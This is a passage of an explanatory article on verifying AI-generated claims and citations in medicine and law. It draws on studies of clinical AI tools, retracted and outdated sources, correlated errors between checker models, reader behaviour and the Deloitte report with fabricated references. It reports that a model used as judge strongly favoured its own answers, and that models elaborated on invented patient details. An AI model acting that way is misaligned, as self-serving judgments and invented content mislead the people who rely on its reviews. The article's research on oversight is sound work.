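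Two studies published in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether such tools are better than general models. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that general models did better. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. One referee had objected that the study's first version had "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions, but allowed that general models might well score highly on standard benchmarks.

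Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each answer. Each system's score is its wins minus its losses, as a share of all its comparisons. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%.

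Several features of the study favored OpenEvidence. The questions came from its own users, the company sent out the surveys, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among doctors without accounts, and it fell to 14.1% on questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark. Doctors also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which may have hurt GPT-5.5, whose answers were usually shorter.

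The study is weak evidence about citations. Its main results come from doctors who rated source quality and verifiability, as well as accuracy, after reading the answers with the citations removed. Two doctors who judged the same pair agreed on verifiability hardly more than chance would predict. The results were similar when other doctors saw the citations, but the median submission took 127 seconds, which leaves little time to open a paper and compare it with a claim. The ratings show which answers doctors preferred, but a doctor choosing a tool would also need a count of unsupported statements, like the one from SourceCheckup.

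Models could not have replaced the doctors as judges. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same pairs, it strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings tended to be the opposite of the doctors'. The models did generally agree with the doctors on which system was best.

### Guidelines that are out of date or from another country

Medicine has no equivalent of a legal citator that covers all guidelines. The US government ran a central catalog, the National Guideline Clearinghouse, until its funding ended in 2018.

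Even a small, carefully chosen collection can contain conflicting advice from different years. The four guidelines in *Verifiable by Construction* include a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease, which covers blood pressure and cholesterol among other topics, and newer guidelines on blood pressure (2025) and cholesterol (2026). A model that quotes the 2019 text on cholesterol can pass every test of whether the source supports its answer and still give superseded advice.

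*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) had eight models answer 16,501 questions from memory. The questions came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the trials of a treatment and change as new trials appear. All eight models relied to some extent on outdated knowledge. BioMistral and PMC-Llama, which had further training on full biomedical papers, were the most likely to mention specific studies. Those mentions make an answer look better sourced, but later trials may have contradicted the studies.

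*Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that checks patient records against separately stored guidelines rather than relying on the model's memory. Medical experts choose the guidelines because the model was poor at suggesting the right ones.

Two current guidelines can also disagree. The threshold for high blood pressure is 130/80 in the American guideline and 140/90 in the British one for readings taken in a clinic. A patient with a clinic reading of 134/82 therefore has high blood pressure under the American guideline but not the British one, and a model can cite a genuine, current source for either answer.

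In *Promise or Precaution*, Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenEvidence adapts to the user's country. In mid-2025, 11 clinicians in six countries asked it about ten standard cases, giving their location in each question. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. But most of the references came from the United States, and none came from poorer countries in the Global South. An answer for a Canadian doctor about a suspected heart attack left out the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines, and an answer about a feverish child in Kenya didn't mention malaria.

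The study was small, only three of the raters worked in the United States, and the raters were also the researchers. OpenEvidence has probably changed since then. Still, a claim checker can't find an error like the missing malaria diagnosis, because every sentence in the answer may be true and well supported.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers, or formally withdraw them, usually because of serious error or misconduct. A retracted paper normally stays online with a notice attached, but copies made earlier don't have the notice. A model trained on those copies has no record of the retraction.

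Mike Thelwall and colleagues tested whether a model takes retractions into account in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025). They chose 217 widely discussed papers, most of them retracted and the rest suspect for other reasons, and asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of each 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the replies were positive. GPT-4o mini was a small model and had no search tool, so the results show gaps in what it learned from training and don't measure how current products with search behave.

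This is a problem that a registry can partly solve. PubMed labels retracted papers, and Crossref, which registers DOIs, bought the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it free. A program can look up each cited DOI or PubMed number and flag any that appear there. The lookup is cheap and, if the number is right, raises very few false alarms. It will still miss several kinds of error:

- The answer repeats a retracted finding without citing the paper.
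- The answer cites a review or guideline that relied on the retracted paper. The review has its own number, and nobody has retracted it.
- The journal hasn't acted yet. Retractions often come years after publication.

The first two require tracing where a finding came from, which looking up the cited document doesn't do. A flag also needs interpreting, because the claim may still be true. For example, the journal may have retracted the paper for plagiarism, or five sound trials may have reached the same result. In either case, the answer needs a different source.

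### True in general, wrong for this patient

A doctor needs a claim that applies to a particular patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, published in October 2026, considers whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation, including the type of study, the population and how current the source is.

The claim "low-dose aspirin is recommended for prevention" has a good source for some patients but could harm others. American guidelines recommend discussing 81 mg a day with pregnant women at high risk of preeclampsia. For healthy people over 70, the 2019 guideline advises against routine low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, because of the risk of bleeding.

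Kidney function can have the same effect. Metformin is a standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, and a model can easily find a guideline that supports prescribing it. But the American label rules it out for patients whose estimated kidney filtration rate is below 30. A support check would pass the recommendation even for these patients, because it only compares the recommendation with the guideline. To catch the error, a checker would also have to read the patient's test results and identify the low filtration rate as a reason not to prescribe the drug.

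The description of the patient may also be wrong. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 short case descriptions, each with one fabricated detail, such as a lab test, physical sign or disease that doesn't exist. They counted a reply as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

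The models did so in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A prompt designed to reduce the errors cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Making the output less random did not help. Respan, a software vendor, reports that a 2026 follow-up found a rate of 65% for GPT-5 under the default instructions, which would make it worse than GPT-4o on this test.

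These rates measure how often the models accepted a false premise, a mistake legal research systems also made. Because every case contained a false premise, the rates don't show how often a doctor would get a misleading reply. Patient records do contain errors, such as a note copied from another patient's file, and a model that builds on the error makes it look confirmed.

Registries could help here if a program checked the question as well as the answer. An invented disease has no diagnosis code, and an invented drug isn't in RxNorm, so a lookup could flag either before the model replied. The lookup would not catch a wrong result for a real test. If someone types a creatinine level of 0.9 instead of 2.9, failing kidneys look healthy, and a model that recommends metformin can cite the right guideline for it.

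## Combining the checks, and the cost of the human one

No single method answers all four questions about a claim, so a careful developer runs several in sequence:

1. Fetch relevant documents from a collection that someone keeps up to date.
2. Have the model answer from them and quote a passage for each claim. Software confirms that the passage is in the document.
3. Look up every named case, paper, code, drug or package in a registry, and compare the details.
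4. Have a checker decide whether the source supports the claim, using the text around the quoted passage as well.
5. Look for a later record that overrules, replaces or retracts the source.
6. Deliver the claims that pass. Delete the rest, mark them as uncertain or send them to a person.

Checking that a source exists before judging whether it supports a claim saves work, because a checker can't compare a claim with a source that doesn't exist, and a lookup costs less than running a judge model. The two-stage reference checker similarly passes only unresolved references to a model.

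Disagreement between repeated answers can also help decide what a person should check. In *SpanUQ* (2026), annotators judged 77.7% of 291 highly uncertain pieces of text to be wrong. But 8.6% of the low-uncertainty pieces were wrong too, because the model had made the same false claim every time.

### What the sequence leaves behind

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 claims, each with a source, and 100 of the claims are faulty. The rates in this example are illustrative, and each check catches only its own kind of fault.

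| Fault | Claims | Check | Detection rate | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source doesn't exist | 10 | Registry lookup | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Source doesn't support the claim | 60 | Support checker | 80% | 48 | 12 |
| Source is out of date | 20 | Currency check | 75% | 15 | 5 |
| Source is current but wrong | 10 | None | – | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | | 72 | 28 |

The checks also flag some of the 900 good claims. With a false positive rate of 1%, the lookup flags 9 of them. The support checker, at 10%, flags 89 of the remaining 891, and the currency check, at 1%, flags 8 of those still left. In total, 106 of the 178 flags are false alarms, so their precision is 40%.

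A person who reviews only the flagged claims has 178 to read instead of 1,000. At three minutes each, that takes about 9 hours instead of 50. The other 822 claims go out unread, and 28 of them (3.4%) are faulty.

A detection rate of 80% may be too high an estimate for professional work. The best legal citation checker in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) had an F1 score of 68.8%, and misrepresented content was the hardest kind of error to detect.

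### Two checkers that miss the same errors

The obvious improvement is to add a second support checker and flag a claim if either checker marks it as unsupported. If each misses 20% of unsupported claims, multiplying the miss rates suggests that only 4% would get past both. This assumes that the second checker is no more likely to miss the claims the first one missed than any other unsupported claims.

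Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the correct formula. If the checkers' miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Multiplying two checkers' miss rates gives the share of false claims missed by both only if their misses are independent. If one checker misses 10% of false claims and the other misses 5%, the product is 0.5%, but the share missed by both can be as high as 5%.

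The next table adds a second checker to the example, with the same error rates as the first. It assumes that the two checkers' false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

| Correlation between the checkers | Unsupported claims that both miss (of 60) | Good claims that at least one flags (of 891) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.4 | 169 |
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 149 |
| 1 (identical) | 12 | 89 |

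The middle row uses the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text verdicts of 15 open models. At that correlation, twice as many faults get through as you would get by multiplying the two checkers' miss rates. The second checker still catches about seven more faults, but it also flags about 60 more good claims. If the two checkers are identical, the second flags nothing new.

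Choosing models from different families helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another way of reading the activity it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more. The paper also cites a finding that nine leading judge models together provide only about as much independent information as two votes.

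Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models and general language models made many of the same grading errors, so using them in sequence gained little.

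Checkers that rely on the same evidence also miss some of the same errors, because none of them can account for an exception that the search failed to return. Adding a second search may therefore help more than adding a second checker.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

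### How often readers open the sources

A person does the last check in the sequence, and that check also has a detection rate and a false positive rate. These rates matter only if the person looks at the source, and most readers don't.

Researchers at the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary. People clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to those pages. The count covers just the first three sources, and many searches were probably too trivial to need checking.

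People with more reason to check do so more often, but still not very often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of one such tool had an average click rate of 5.5% for high-quality reports but only 3.8% for low-quality ones, which most needed checking.

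People describe themselves as more careful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US users of AI, in which only 39 said they never verified responses and 14 said they always did. Nearly everyone else said "sometimes", which could mean opening one source in a hundred.

People facing legal trouble don't necessarily check AI answers more carefully. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 reports on Reddit of people using AI for legal advice. Most didn't mention checking the answers, though some of these people may have done so without saying it. A minority compared answers from several models, which is a weak test if the models share errors.

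### Citations that raise trust without supporting anything

Unopened citations still affect readers. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions in March 2024 and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either search results for the answer or random links from other people's questions.

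Citations raised trust even when they were random, although random links raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised it no more than one did. People checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and checking meant no more than hovering over the number to see the web address. When people checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). Seeing the address was apparently enough to remove the extra trust that random links had added.

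How often a chatbot cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In Suzgun and colleagues' test of news chatbots, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often (in 84.7% of responses) but was right 93.7% of the time. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of responses and was less accurate.

Layout can lead people to check sources more. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people writing essays with a chatbot hovered over source cards an average of 33 times when the cards were in a sidebar and 26 times when they were in a footer. Both averages were significantly higher than for designs that hid the sources until the user hovered or clicked.

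Labels that state the system's confidence are less promising. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a sample chatbot answer, some with a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. These had small effects on trust, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In earlier interviews, one user took high confidence to mean the system had already double-checked the answer. A reader who interprets a missing flag the same way would skip all 28 faults left in the example.

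### What helps a reviewer find errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how well people check answers when checking is their only task. They gave 162 people 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles, with 30% of the answers wrong on average. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched each answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

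Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 81–86%, but the groups made different mistakes. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
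| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The explanations nearly halved both the time taken and the share of errors caught. If a reviewer with the full article did as well as the participants who had it, they would miss 19 of the 72 flagged faults in the 1,000-claim example, bringing the total left in to 47. With the explanations, the total would be about 71. The flags might make a reviewer more alert than these participants were.

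Part of the harm came from the instructions. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer (although its output sometimes contradicted the answer), but they told participants that another AI would check whether the answer was correct. An impartial checker should do less harm. In the DeepFact study, specialists became much more accurate after reviewing AI checkers' verdicts. The passages also worked less well for lists and summaries, where the evidence is spread across an article.

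Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

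Highlighting parts of an answer has mixed effects. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts an answer relied on cut verification time by nearly 25%, but faster checks aren't necessarily better. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), factuality scores lowered trust among people who had missed the errors and raised it among those who had already found them.

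*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that highlights doubtful passages for lawyers. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the nine transcripts in the study averaged about 3,760 lines. One model extracts the facts from the transcript with their page and line numbers, then compares them with a summary. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited lines give the amount but don't say the policy was life insurance, so the program marks the citation as insufficient.

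The paper reports no experiment with lawyers, so we don't know whether the highlights help them catch more errors. It does cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text reduced legal experts' editing time.

Human reviewers also raise false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts re-examined a small sample of text that annotators had marked as wrong, and slightly over half of it contained no error. The annotators had probably failed to find the relevant fact in a long source.

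### The verification-value paradox

Since human checking takes time, it could cancel out what the model saves. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this often happens in law. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawyers must verify everything a model produces, because they answer for its accuracy.
2. Any gain in efficiency brings a matching increase in the cost of verification.
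3. So the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible.

The net value of using AI is the time and money it saves minus the time and money spent checking its answers. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025), a newspaper commentary, argues that the more lawyers trust AI, the more damaging its mistakes become and the more important it is to check.

Lawyers must verify every citation in a court filing, but American guidance is less strict about other work. Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence* that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier tests of the tool give a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams objects that nobody has published the task-by-task error rates a lawyer would need to use this permission safely.

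Document review is an exception, because lawyers can measure the error rate themselves. Suppose software sorts 100,000 documents and rejects 90,000 as irrelevant. If lawyers read a random 1,000 of the rejected documents and find 5 relevant ones, the software has missed about 450 relevant documents in total. They can then decide whether that is acceptable without reading the other 89,000. Lawyers can't do this with a single generated brief, because there is no large set of documents to sample.

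**Does checking take as much time as it saves?** LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a model that replaces ten hours of legal research and cites 25 cases. The article estimates that checking them could take eight hours or more, which is about 19 minutes per case. At that rate, the lawyer saves at most two hours, compared with nearly eight if each case took five minutes to check.

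A careful lawyer researching by hand would also have read the 25 cases, so most of the eight hours isn't extra work caused by using AI. The model saves the time it takes to find the cases and draft the text, minus the time wasted on bad leads. The saving is large when finding takes much longer than checking, and small when the work is mostly reading and judgment. For example, a lawyer might need an hour to find one admission in a 3,760-line transcript, but only a minute to read it once a model has given the page and line.

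Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, argues that lawyers already verify the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. It also criticizes Yuvaraj for not measuring lawyers' time, but offers no measurements of its own. A lawyer replied in the comments that searching for an invented case can take a long time because the search never succeeds. A registry lookup shortens that search if the database is nearly complete. The commenter also pointed out that lawyers have to check for what the model left out, which is much harder to do quickly.

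### What the answer leaves out

Suppose a model writes a memo for a landlord that cites four court decisions. All four exist, support the claims and are still good law. The memo omits a fifth decision, from the state's highest court, that goes against the landlord. The memo still passes every check in the sequence, because each check starts from something in the memo.

Williams separates errors of commission, which are present in the text, from errors of omission, which are not. A reviewer can check a misquoted case against the record, but nothing in the memo points to the missing decision, so the reviewer has to redo the research to find it. Someone who has already researched the subject may notice the gap at once, while someone who used the model to avoid the research won't. For this kind of error, Yuvaraj's second premise is close to true. Williams reports that a New York judge called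 a similar fault a major problem in AI-generated filings, which sometimes ignored appeals court decisions that controlled the case.

Omissions are easier to find when the sources form a closed set. The deposition prototype lists every fact it extracted from the transcript and shows which ones the summary lacks, so the lawyer can look through the list instead of rereading the testimony. But a language model produces the list, so the list may also have gaps. For open-ended research, the closest equivalent is a separate search by someone who hasn't seen the answer.

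### The report that Deloitte partly refunded

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, the work was an "independent assurance review", and the final report appeared on 4 July 2025.

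Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed errors in the published report and alerted the media. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released correspondence that includes a journalist's enquiry about the doubtful references. One of these cited exact page numbers in a 2021 book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. The report also contained an invented quotation from a real Federal Court case. *Deloitte to part repay government over dodgy AI report* (Johnson, 2025) identifies the case as *Amato v the Commonwealth*.

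Deloitte admitted using AI in the report. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, describe a corrected version that appeared in October with a rewritten reference list and omitted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. CFO Dive puts the refund at just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract.

Whatever checks Deloitte and the department made before publication missed these errors. A written rule might not have helped. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output.

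Yuvaraj cites the Deloitte report as a sign of negligence claims to come. The example supports the premise that professionals must verify their work, but it doesn't show that verification costs too much. Someone with no knowledge of welfare law could have exposed a nonexistent book within minutes by searching a library catalog, and the invented quotation by searching the text of the judgment.
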